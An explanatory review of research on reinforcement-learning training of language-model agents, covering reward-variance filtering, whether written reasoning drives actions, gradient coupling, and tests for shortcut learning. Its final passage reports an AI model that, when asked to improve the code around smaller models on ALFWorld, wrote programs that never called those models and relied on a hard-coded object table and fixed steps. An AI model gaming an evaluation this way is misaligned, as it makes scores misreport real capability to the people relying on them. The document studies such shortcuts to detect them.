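In an unfiltered training run, Wang and colleagues found that matching accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. They trace this to tasks on which all the agent's attempts earn similar rewards, so training has little difference in reward to learn from.

The argument can be made precise. For an input *x*, let *A* be an attempt's reward minus the average reward for that input. Let *s* be the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make the attempt more likely. The task gradient, the part of the update that comes from the reward, is the average of *A* times *s*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

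$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\mid x\big]}$$

Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and the agent solves one board 50% of the time and another 99% of the time. The reward variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first board and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. The square roots are 0.5 and about 0.1, so if the other factor is equal, the limit for the second board is about a fifth as high.

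Other parts of the update, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model and an entropy bonus that encourages varied output, don't depend on the reward. Wang and colleagues call these regularization. If the second factor above is 1 and the regularization gradient has size 0.1, regularization accounts for at least 17% of the combined size on the first board (0.1/0.6) and at least 50% on the second (0.1/0.2). When Wang and colleagues sorted real training prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularization gradient stayed flat.

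It is less clear why regularization should make the reasoning ignore the input. The reference model's reasoning does depend on its input, so a penalty for drifting from that model should help preserve the dependence. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that an agent that stays close enough to its reference model must also keep a similar mutual information.

The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. It rewards varied reasoning for each input, and if that variety grows faster than the total variety across inputs, the mutual information between input and reasoning has to fall. But in the paper's training curves, reasoning stayed dependent on the input in runs that used entropy or KL regularization as a remedy, and lost that dependence in the baseline. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that models learn little from low-variance tasks than to the claim that regularization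 erases the input's influence.

The bound also describes GRPO poorly. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the mean squared advantage is 1 for any group with mixed results, however small the variance. The task gradient doesn't have to shrink as the variance falls, but it gets noisier. Wang and colleagues show that if the reward has a random component, the minimum noise in the update grows in proportion to 1/Var(*R*|*x*). The same division magnified tiny differences in the prediction reward that made Wang's ALFWorld agents collapse.

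### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy is to leave low-variance tasks out of the update. After the agent has attempted every task in the batch several times, a program ranks the tasks by the variance of their rewards. It keeps the highest-ranked tasks until their variances add up to at least 90% of the batch's total. Suppose eight tasks have variances of 6, 5, 4, 2.5, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 20. The first four add up to 17.5 and the first five to 18.5, so the program keeps five tasks and drops the other three. DAPO's rule is milder and removes only groups with uniform results.

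Wang and colleagues name seven environments: Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop, SearchQA, MetaMathQA (mathematics questions with several tries), Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) and DeepCoder (programming problems). ALFWorld isn't among them. Their main comparison covers four of these environments. The table gives the highest success rate during training, in percent, without and with filtering.

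| Model and method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |

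Including models and methods not shown here, filtering raised the peak in 30 of 40 comparisons and lowered it in eight. For the text-only models, the average gain was about 11 points on Sokoban but only 1.5 on FrozenLake and 0.5 on Countdown, where most models were already close to 100%. A model that also processes images gained far more on FrozenLake, rising from 19.5% to 79.0% when it received the grid as an image.

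The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report what appears to be the same comparison in four places, using Qwen2.5-3B with eight tasks and 16 attempts at each, and filtering improved the score by 8.0, 10.7, 16.0 and about 20 points. But a run without filtering that used 128 different boards with one attempt at each also reached 23.6%, as high as two of the filtered runs. Practicing on more boards may therefore provide some of the same benefit without filtering. Filtering also makes each training step 26% to 41% faster, since fewer attempts enter the update.

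Filtering can also lower success. With GRPO on FrozenLake, all the tasks had similar reward variances, so the filter could barely distinguish between them, and success fell by 5.0 points in one test. As a check before training, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' reward variances by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 here, but 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. The filter also stopped helping on FrozenLake when at least 80% of moves were random, because differences in reward then came mostly from luck.

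### Does input-dependent reasoning explain success?

One form of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success across runs with different amounts of regularization and filtering. Entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. *RAGEN-2* correctly describes the first correlation as far stronger, but it is still moderate and accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how the runs rank. The differences in filtering could also have raised both mutual information and task success without one causing the other.

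A more direct experiment divided each Sokoban batch into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agents trained on the two most varied quarters reached 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. The measure of input dependence fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.73. This is good evidence that varied rewards make a task more useful for training. It doesn't show whether the agents did better because they reasoned better or because they had more to learn, since tasks with varied rewards are also the ones the agent can solve only sometimes.

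Another set of Sokoban runs is harder to reconcile with the theory. The table shows accuracy on the matching test when each run was most successful.

| Tasks used in the update | Peak success | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Highest variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 84% |
| Half with the highest variance | 44% | 89% |
| Half with the lowest variance | 29% | 47% |
| Any with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% |
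| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% |

Matching accuracy was lowest in the most successful run and highest in the least successful. Training on only the half of the tasks with the lowest variance also beat training on all of them, although according to the theory those tasks should do the most damage. A separate test kept every task but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. This raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

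Matching accuracy is therefore a useful warning that reasoning has become generic, but a poor substitute for measuring success. Even in the unfiltered run, matching accuracy was 54% when success peaked, far above the 12.5% expected by chance, so the reasoning still had some connection to the board.

Wang and colleagues also treat shrinking reasoning as a sign of template collapse. They found that reasoning got shorter in eight training runs, including one on Sokoban that used their filter, which is meant to prevent collapse. Length alone is therefore weak evidence of collapse. A trained agent may also write less because it no longer needs to work out every step.

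### Actions with and without reasoning

Reasoning can describe the situation accurately and still have no effect on what the agent does. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing the actions the same model chose with and without reasoning first. To prevent reasoning, they started the response with the marker that begins an action, so the model had to act at once. If training mainly makes reasoning more useful, the advantage of reasoning first should grow.

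They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on successful GPT-5.4 episodes from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the tool-calling benchmark BFCL. During supervised fine-tuning, actions chosen with and without reasoning improved in parallel on validation data and agreed with each other increasingly often. The same pattern held when the agents played ALFWorld themselves. Success was higher with reasoning, but the gap stayed about the same across checkpoints.

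The effect of a single decision can be hard to see over a whole episode, so Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions in the same situation. The share of cases in which it preferred the action chosen after reasoning was also stable. Human judges checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 93%.

The growing agreement is partly inevitable. If the model is right 90% of the time without reasoning and 95% of the time with it, the two actions must agree at least 85% of the time, whatever role reasoning plays. The constant gap between performance with and without reasoning is better evidence, but it also means that reasoning helped agents throughout training.

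A constant gap between success rates with and without reasoning can hide an improvement. Suppose success rises from 30% to 60% without reasoning and from 40% to 70% with it. The gap is 10 points both times, but reasoning at first prevents 10 of every 70 failures (14%) and later prevents 10 of every 40 (25%). The comparison shows that much of what the agent learns from written reasoning ends up in its immediate reaction to the prompt, but it doesn't show that the agent has gotten worse at reasoning.

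### Replacing the reasoning

Liu and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the reasoning and the prompt favored different actions. They replaced the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen text that had led to a different action, cut that text off at various points, and made the model act immediately. As supervised training went on, the models increasingly chose the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. This happened in all three environments and was stronger on unfamiliar kinds of task, perhaps because the models' reasoning is less reliable there.

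The evidence for reinforcement learning is similar but less extensive. Over 200 steps of GRPO, the actions chosen with and without reasoning tended to match more often at more successful checkpoints, and substituting different reasoning again became less likely to change the models' actions.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore inserted reasoning, for example when it has to cool a tomato and the reasoning is about cleaning a cloth. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose between an expert's action and one that the untrained model had suggested. On 400 held-out pairs of ALFWorld actions, the model followed inserted wrong reasoning 81.75% of the time before this training and 28.25% afterwards. The same training also raised Qwen3-8B's success in new ALFWorld rooms from 39.3% to 59.5%.

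A fairer test would use cases where the first reaction is wrong and the reasoning is right. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task with many such cases in *Computation, Not Memory*. An agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job reverses the lock on one file and reports which one, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can work this out only by combining the starting state with everything that has happened since.

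Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% with reasoning. Filler of the same length didn't have this effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history in which one file's lock status was reversed, the model acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

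They also found that relying on the prompt can cause errors. In 75 situations, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event then locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of them, compared with 10 when its old notes were missing from the prompt. New reasoning helped the model notice the change, but with the notes in the prompt it still moved the locked file in 21.

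In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning about a small maze with a key and a locked door, and forced it to choose a move each time. The model changed its preferred move six times on average, then settled on one about halfway through its reasoning, usually long before announcing a choice. When the researchers inserted most of the reasoning from another decision, 68.9% of the forced moves followed the inserted text. The model therefore seems to choose its move mostly in the first half of its reasoning, and to spend the second half mostly elaborating on that decision.

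Neither study trained its models on the game in question, so the two studies don't contradict the finding that training makes agents more resistant to substituted reasoning. They show that reasoning can control the action in models of similar size, especially when the right move isn't obvious from the prompt. In ALFWorld the next step is often obvious, and an agent that has practiced thousands of similar games may have little left to reason about.

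### Why the prompt might dominate

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on length. An agent's prompt contains the task, the history and the current observation, and is usually much longer than its reasoning. While the model writes the action, nearly 80% of its attention falls on the prompt. This affects training as well as use. Along one of the paths by which the model learns, the training signal reaching an earlier token *i* is

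$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i}=\alpha_i\,\delta$$

Here *L* is the loss on a piece of the action, *vᵢ* is the information that token *i* passes on, αᵢ is the attention it receives, and δ is an error signal shared by all tokens. Tokens that receive more attention therefore receive more of the signal. Liu and colleagues measured the gradients directly and found that 73% to 85% fell on the prompt, depending on the model and environment.

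The 80% figure is less striking once the prompt's length is taken into account. If a prompt has 900 tokens, the reasoning has 100, and 80% of the attention goes to the prompt, each reasoning token still gets on average more than twice as much attention as each prompt token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect is mechanical, but argue that the total is what matters for training. They add that more than half of the positions with the most attention are in the prompt, but a random selection would give a similar result when most of the text is prompt.

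Their comparison with shorter prompts is more informative. Agreement between answers with and without reasoning did not increase during training on MATH, MedQA and GPQA, which consist of mathematics, medical and science questions. This fits the explanation, but the prompts differ in more than length. A model can seldom guess the answer to a difficult mathematics problem without working it out, whereas an agent's history often suggests the next action.

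### Masking action tokens

If training on actions strengthens the direct route from prompt to action, training on fewer of them should weaken it. Liu and colleagues randomly selected 30% of the training examples and removed the final action from the loss, so that these examples taught the model only to reason:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoT}}=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reasoning}}\log p(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_{<t})$$

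The other 70% were used to train both reasoning and action as usual. For reinforcement learning, they made the same change to 30% of the samples and left the advantages unchanged.

The held-out tasks were Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place in ALFWorld, the last task type of each topic in ScienceWorld, and long-context tasks in BFCL. The results in the table are for Qwen3-8B after supervised training and appear to cover these held-out tasks. DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another, and FRODO is an earlier method for making answers follow from reasoning.

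| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 55% | 25% | 58% |
| Supervised, with masking | 63% | 27% | 62% |
| DPO | 59% | 29% | 62% |
| FRODO | 61% | 30% | 64% |
| DPO, with masking | 65% | 35% | 67% |

Masking improved supervised training in all three environments, but FRODO did better than masking alone in two of them. Combining masking with DPO gave the best results. With masking, the supervised models also stopped growing more resistant to substituted reasoning, at least when Liu and colleagues inserted only a short part of it. The advantage of reasoning before acting was generally larger in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while the changes in BFCL were mixed.

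The amount of masking made little difference to ALFWorld success, which stayed between 60% and 63% with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of examples masked. If learning from actions were the main cause of the problem, masking more of them should have helped more, unless having fewer actions to learn from canceled out the benefit. Reasoning also often ends by naming the chosen action, so the model can still learn which action to choose when the action is masked. Masking an equal number of random tokens would show whether the benefit comes from masking actions in particular or just from training on less text.

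The results after GRPO cover both familiar and held-out tasks.

| Model | Environment | Familiar tasks, GRPO | Familiar tasks, with masking | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 82% | 83% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 46% | 49% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 69% | 71% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 95% | 95% | 86% | 89% |
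| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 57% | 61% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 74% | 77% | 63% | 69% |

Masking improved all six results on held-out tasks, by an average of 4.3 points, about twice the average gain on familiar tasks. Each result is an average over three runs, but the smaller gains could still be chance, because success on similar held-out tasks varied by 4 to 5 points between runs in the experiments on replaced task descriptions. Model size mattered much more than masking in ALFWorld. With ordinary GRPO, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised success on the held-out task types from 44% to 86%, while masking raised the smaller model's success only to 52%.

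## How rewarding good actions can strengthen similar bad ones

Training can raise an agent's success rate without removing a bad habit. The agent that Dupty and colleagues trained with GiGPO solved most of its games but mostly repeated itself in the ones it failed. Researchers usually blame the reward, which doesn't separate the useful steps of a successful episode from the useless ones. In 2025, a research team proposed a different cause, gradient coupling, in which an update that makes a good action more likely in one situation can also make a bad action more likely in a similar situation.

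### Do useless steps get rewarded?

GRPO gives a useless step in a successful episode the same score as a useful one, and GiGPO's step scores don't fully solve this. *AdaStep* (2026) describes four ALFWorld episodes in which the agent had to cool an object but cleaned it at a sink. One episode still succeeded because of what the agent did afterwards. Cleaning got an advantage of +4.13 in that episode and −0.74 in each of the three failures. The average was +0.48, so overall the update reinforced an irrelevant action.

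*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training divides credit among actions, makes the related argument that when a long episode has only one score, luck elsewhere in the episode can hide the effect of any single action. The survey attributes the repetitive reasoning of the Echo Trap to this noise.

The gradient-coupling team replied that flawed steps also occur in failed episodes, where they get a negative score. If a step makes failure more likely, its negative scores should outweigh its positive ones.

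### The expected advantage of a mistake

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* for reasons unrelated to a certain mistake. It makes the mistake with probability *q*, and the mistake adds *r* to its chance of failing. Its overall success rate is then 1 − *p* − *qr*. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of *p* + *qr* and a failure has an advantage of *p* + *qr* − 1. Adding up the episodes that contain the mistake gives

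$$q(1-p-r)(p+qr)+q(p+r)(p+qr-1)=qr(q-1)$$

This is negative whenever the mistake is harmful and the agent makes it only some of the time. The other causes of failure cancel out.

For example, let *p* be 0.2, *q* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.2. In 100 attempts, the agent makes the mistake 50 times and succeeds in 30 of those attempts. Of the 50 attempts without the mistake, 40 succeed. The overall success rate is 70%, so each success has an advantage of +0.3 and each failure has −0.7. The advantages for the attempts with the mistake add up to 30 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.7 = −5, or −0.05 averaged over all 100 attempts. The mistake gets a positive advantage more often than a negative one, but the total is negative because the negative advantages are larger in size.

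With the same *r*, the result is −0.018 whether *q* is 0.1 or 0.9. A rare mistake gets little correction because there are few episodes to learn from, and a common one also gets little because the group average already includes the lost reward, which leaves few better episodes to compare it with.

Suppressing one action raises the probability of others, some of which may also be bad. The team calls this the squeezing effect. For instance, an agent might choose among three actions with success rates of 40%, 50% and 90%, taking them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Training pushes the first action down so strongly that the second becomes slightly more likely, even though its success rate is also below the agent's average. The third gains much more, so the team argues that squeezing alone shouldn't stop an agent from eventually preferring the good action.

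Data from real episodes partly support the reply. In *ProAS* (2026), 93.1% of the actions that made no progress in ALFWorld, and 76.1% of those in WebShop, occurred in failed GRPO episodes. Wang and colleagues, who compared update rules on ALFWorld, also saw more prolonged wandering in failed episodes. But failed episodes often run to the step limit, so they would contain many useless actions even if those actions had caused none of the failures.

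*ProAS* reports an intervention that gives better evidence of harm. The researchers took one failed 50-step episode, blocked the agent's original action at a chosen step and sampled 50 new continuations. The agent succeeded in 24% of continuations when they blocked its action at step 3, 16% at step 28, 10% at step 40 and 0% at step 47. Blocking an earlier action also leaves the agent more time to recover, and the researchers don't treat this single episode as a general estimate.

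### What the calculation leaves out

The reply applies better to harmful steps than to useless ones. If a detour adds no risk of failure, *r* is zero and so is the detour's expected advantage. With a limit of 50 steps, opening one unnecessary drawer usually adds no such risk, so reinforcement learning neither encourages nor discourages it systematically.

The formula also describes an average over unlimited attempts. If an agent makes a mistake in 90% of episodes, all eight episodes in a group will contain it in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸). The advantages in each of these groups add up to zero, so they provide no evidence that the mistake is harmful. In the other groups, the mistake can still be favored by chance, as cleaning was in the *AdaStep* example. The formula rules out a systematic reward for harmful mistakes but doesn't refute the survey's argument about noise.

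It also treats *r* as fixed, although the harm from a mistake changes as the agent gets better at recovering. Most importantly for the gradient-coupling hypothesis, it assumes that training on one situation has no effect on others.

### How a similar action can outweigh the correction

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one action changes the probabilities of others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, give the approximate change for a single token as

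$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\|g_j\|^2+\sum_{k\ne j}A_k\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big)$$

Here *pⱼ* is the probability of token *j*, *A* is an advantage, η is the learning rate and *N* is the number of tokens in the batch. The gradient *gⱼ* is the direction to move the parameters to make token *j* more likely. The first term is token *j*'s own reward signal. The second adds the signals from all other tokens, each weighted by how closely its gradient aligns with *gⱼ*.

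Suppose going to cabinet 1 is right in one game because the agent hasn't searched it yet. In another game, the agent has just found cabinet 1 empty, but the prompt looks almost the same. Rewarding the action in the first game can make the agent more likely to repeat its search in the second.

The gradient-coupling team models this with two actions. The good one has probability *q₁* and lowers the risk of failure by ξ*r*. The bad one has probability *q₂* and raises it by *r*. If a fraction δ of the good action's update carries over, the total push on the bad action is

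$$-r\,q_2(1-q_2)+\delta\xi r\,q_1(1-q_1)$$

With *r* = 0.2, ξ = 1, δ = 0.6 and *q₁* = 0.5, the second term is +0.03. These values are only illustrative.

| Probability of the bad action | Its own correction | Push from the good action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.018 | +0.030 | +0.012 |
| 0.5 | −0.050 | +0.030 | −0.020 |
| 0.9 | −0.018 | +0.030 | +0.012 |

The correction lowers the bad action's probability only while that probability is between about 0.18 and 0.82. Above 0.82, the action becomes steadily more likely, and the team calls this range the "danger zone". Below 0.18, the action also becomes more likely, but only until its probability reaches 0.18. This example doesn't quite match the team's expectation that the correction will outweigh the reinforcement again once a mistake is rare.

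But the push shrinks as the good action becomes more likely. When the good action's probability reaches 0.9, the push drops to about +0.011, which is smaller than the correction for any mistake with a probability between about 0.06 and 0.94. In this model, coupling mainly delays the removal of a mistake. It can make a mistake permanent only if the mistake has become almost certain by the time the push fades.

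### Evidence for gradient coupling

The team found that ALFWorld prompts resemble one another more than mathematics problems do. They also showed that a single training step on one example shifts the probabilities of others, and that some repeated actions become more consistent during training. The probability shift is the most direct evidence. Prompts could look alike just because they share the same instructions, and actions could repeat for many reasons, including that there is no penalty for extra steps.

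*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compared gradients across 16 episodes. Tool-use gradients from different episodes pointed in similar directions, as did reasoning gradients, but tool-use gradients were nearly at right angles to reasoning gradients. An update to the actions in one episode can therefore easily affect the actions in another. The comparison didn't separate good actions from bad ones, so this effect may be mostly useful.

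Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found the opposite kind of interference: punishing failed episodes also made successful ones less likely. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on ALFWorld and WebShop with GRPO and GiGPO. The models' internal representations of successful and failed episodes overlapped heavily. In several runs, the probability of valid episodes fell and the output became much more random, with more repeated sentences and invented product details. Just before this happened in one case on WebShop, gradients from failed episodes were more closely aligned with the rest of the group than gradients from successful ones. Afterwards, this difference had largely disappeared.

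In their work on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that coupling is strong mostly between identical tokens that the model predicts with low confidence. If the model gives the same token probabilities of π₁ and π₂ in two places, the coupling strength is roughly proportional to (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). When they left such tokens out of an update, the related token ended up less likely about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

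The push on a mistake weakens as the agent becomes more confident in it, but the token's own correction weakens faster because it contains the factor (1 − π) twice. If the good and bad actions both have probability 0.5, the factors for the push and the correction are both 0.25. If the bad action's probability rises to 0.9 while the good one's stays at 0.5, the factor is 0.05 for the push and only 0.01 for the correction. Both are small, so the mistake may persist partly because training hardly changes it in either direction.

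### Coupling can also help

Cheng and colleagues argue that coupling is often useful. Successful and failed attempts at the same problem share many words, and the opposite signals on those words largely cancel, leaving the signal on words more typical of success. In their experiments, training on successful attempts alone mostly strengthened formatting and stock phrases, while adding failed attempts shifted the emphasis towards reasoning.

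They then kept attempts at the same problem together in one training update and made sure each update included enough successes and failures. Together, the changes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%. Qwen3-4B-Base gained only 1.7 points.

The gradient-coupling experiments on ALFWorld gave a compatible result. With a penalty on the tokens responsible for the similarity between examples, success on new tasks of familiar types fell from 85.9% to 82.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 91.7% to 89.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Many of these tokens were important to the agent's reasoning.

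An agent needs some coupling between actions to learn much from ALFWorld, because what it learns in one game has to carry over to others. A remedy should therefore still let rewards for good actions strengthen other good actions, but reduce how much they strengthen bad ones.

### Training the agent to classify actions

The team's remedy, generative classification disentanglement (GCD), trains the agent to judge actions as well as choose them. The agent sees a situation and a proposed response, reasons about it and labels the action good or bad. A GRPO-style update rewards correct labels. This is meant to make the model represent good and bad actions differently, so that their gradients overlap less.

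A simple rule labels a step as bad if the same observation appears again later, and labels the final step of a successful episode as good. This gives so few good examples that the agent could score well by calling every step bad, so the larger model DeepSeek-V3 identified more good steps. GCD also summarizes the agent's criticisms of its own actions as general advice, which it adds to later prompts.

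The main experiments began with supervised fine-tuning on 300 recorded episodes, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO, GiGPO or RLVMR, another method with step-level rewards. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with GCD. Familiar tasks come from the training set, and new types are those the agent never trained on.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new types | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new types |
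|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 86.7 → 89.8 | 69.7 → 81.5 | 59.4 → 62.7 | 37.5 → 46.1 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 92.9 → 94.8 | 79.8 → 83.9 | 63.2 → 67.9 | 41.4 → 47.6 |
| 1.5B, RLVMR | 85.1 → 87.8 | 72.6 → 78.1 | 63.5 → 65.7 | 40.4 → 42.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 92.3 → 93.4 | 85.1 → 89.8 | 72.4 → 77.3 | 41.4 → 46.1 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 92.8 → 94.4 | 91.4 → 92.4 | 75.0 → 74.2 | 47.6 → 51.3 |
| 7B, RLVMR | 92.3 → 94.4 | 86.7 → 92.3 | 76.3 → 76.3 | 42.9 → 48.4 |

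GCD raised all 12 success rates on new task types. In ALFWorld, the average gain was 5.5 points on new types and 2.1 on familiar tasks. In ScienceWorld, the gains were 5.2 and 2.4 points. Much of this difference arises because agents fail more often on new types, which leaves more room to improve. The gap is smaller as a share of failures. GCD removed 29% of failures on new types and 22% on familiar tasks in ALFWorld, and 9% and 8% in ScienceWorld.

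The team measured a larger gap between the influence of same-class and different-class examples, so GCD did change coupling in the intended direction. But GCD also gives the agent DeepSeek-V3's judgments, extra training and written advice, any of which could raise success, as reproducing meaningless text did for Wang's ALFWorld agents. A better control would turn the same good and bad labels into step rewards, without teaching the agent to classify anything.

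The agent's success also depends on how it learns to classify. When the team added 100 written judgments to the supervised data, success rose from 61.7% to 63.4% for the smaller model and from 65.2% to 66.7% for the larger one. Attaching a separate numerical classifier instead lowered success to 59.5% and 63.7%, respectively. The team attributes the drop to a conflict between the representations that the two tasks need.

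Li and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, uses a separate classifier to predict, for every token, whether the episode succeeded. A useless step in a successful episode therefore gets a "correct" label, which makes SEAL better suited to protecting successful episodes than to finding bad steps within them. Over three GRPO runs, SEAL raised Llama-3.2-3B's average success on WebShop from 67.1% to 77.0%. The same model's gain on ALFWorld, from 91.3% to 94.2%, is less certain because results varied by more than 2 points between runs. Qwen2.5-7B gained only about 1 point in each environment.

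### Comparison with step-level rewards

Step-level rewards are meant to correct each action's score, while GCD is meant to limit which other actions that score affects. The team also trained the 7B agents without supervised fine-tuning, which makes the two approaches easier to compare. The table shows success on new task types.

| Method | ALFWorld, SFT first | ALFWorld, no SFT | ScienceWorld, SFT first | ScienceWorld, no SFT |
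|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.1% | 48.4% | 41.4% | 26.6% |
| GRPO with GCD | 89.8% | 52.3% | 46.1% | 31.2% |
| GiGPO | 91.4% | 67.1% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| GiGPO with GCD | 92.4% | 69.8% | 51.3% | 32.4% |

Without supervised training, switching from GRPO to GiGPO added 18.7 points in ALFWorld, while adding GCD to GRPO added only 3.9. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that coupling is the main problem and step scoring a minor one. A negative expected advantage may not help an agent much if it sees only a few noisy attempts. In ScienceWorld, GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO, but GCD added 4.6 points. The two remedies seem to address partly different problems, and combining them gave the best result in all four columns.

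Supervised training changed both success and the size of these differences more than either remedy did. The team suggests that supervised training removes most bad behavior before reinforcement learning begins, leaving the other methods less to correct.

GCD also slows training. GRPO took 18.5 hours with GCD and 14.3 hours without it, while GiGPO took 9.7 hours. After 150 epochs, which take about as long as 200 epochs of GRPO alone, the smaller GRPO agent with GCD solved 72.5% of ALFWorld games of new types. GRPO alone solved 69.7% after 200 epochs, so most of GCD's 11.8-point advantage came from the last 50 epochs. The team says training GRPO alone for longer wouldn't have closed the gap, because its success rate had already leveled off.

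### Persistent errors and failure on new tasks

Gradient coupling is a good explanation for why an agent keeps making a harmful mistake in situations it often meets in training. The reward should discourage the mistake, but updates from similar situations can slow or cancel the correction. It's less clear how much of the failure on new tasks gradient coupling explains.

If the agent never practices a task type, its bad actions on those tasks are never corrected directly. Only updates from other tasks affect them, so unwanted coupling could do more damage. The team uses this argument to explain why GCD helps most on new task types. The argument fits the results, but GCD removed similar proportions of failures on familiar and new types, which suggests a more general improvement.

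Li and colleagues' search experiments give some further support. Agents were trained on two question sets and tested on five others, using the same search tool. SEAL raised Llama-3.2-3B's average by 4.5 points on the new sets and 2.8 on the familiar ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 2.1 and 0.2 points.

Many shortcuts can persist without coupling because they don't reduce reward in training. For the habit of ignoring failure reports, both *r* and the correction are close to zero in ordinary ALFWorld. Separating good actions from bad ones can't fix this if the habit never lowers reward in the training environment.

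## How to diagnose shortcut learning in a trained agent

Habits that don't reduce reward in training don't lower the success rate either, so a team has to change the conditions to find them. The order of the tests matters because an agent that no longer writes valid commands will fail any test of whether it reads its observations, even if it does read them. It also makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute. Chen and Chen's LOOKOUT tests take 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one H200 graphics processor, while the last step below requires new training runs.

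### Step 1: Scripted baselines and a repeat run

Before testing the agent, the team should measure how well a simple program plays the same games. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends reporting baselines and using an automatic solver to show that the tasks are possible. Patrol, the fixed script, serves as both baseline and solver for ALFWorld's unseen games. If a script like this matches or beats the agent, a high success rate is no evidence that the agent observes much.

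Scripts can also reveal faults in the tests. For example, adding false entries to the action list should sharply lower the score of a script that reads only the list, but not the score of one that reads only the observation. If both keep their scores, the perturbation probably has a bug. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that combined known positive controls like these with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

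For an agent, the null test means running one checkpoint twice on the same games. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 configurations. The highest and lowest success rates within a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Success rates varied even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, because small numerical differences can change an early token and therefore the rest of the episode. ALFWorld's commands are short, so its results may vary less, and the repeat run will show whether they do. The team should also record how many outputs are valid commands.

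### Step 2: Checkpoints on four sets of tasks

Next, the team tests about ten checkpoints on training games, new rooms, held-out task types and another environment. Every score curve should include the starting model, since a low score outside the training games may predate the training. For the same reason, the starting model should already solve some tasks in the other environment.

A team that wants to test an agent on held-out task types has to remove those types before training begins, as Ferraz and colleagues did. If the agent has already trained on all six types, the team must write new ones.

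Even good scores on all these tasks don't rule out a shortcut. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one AI model rewrites the prompts and code around another, whose weights stay fixed. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 feedback from 50 ALFWorld games of three task types. For the two smallest models, it wrote programs that never called the model. One program contained a table of likely places for 47 objects and a fixed sequence of steps for each task type.

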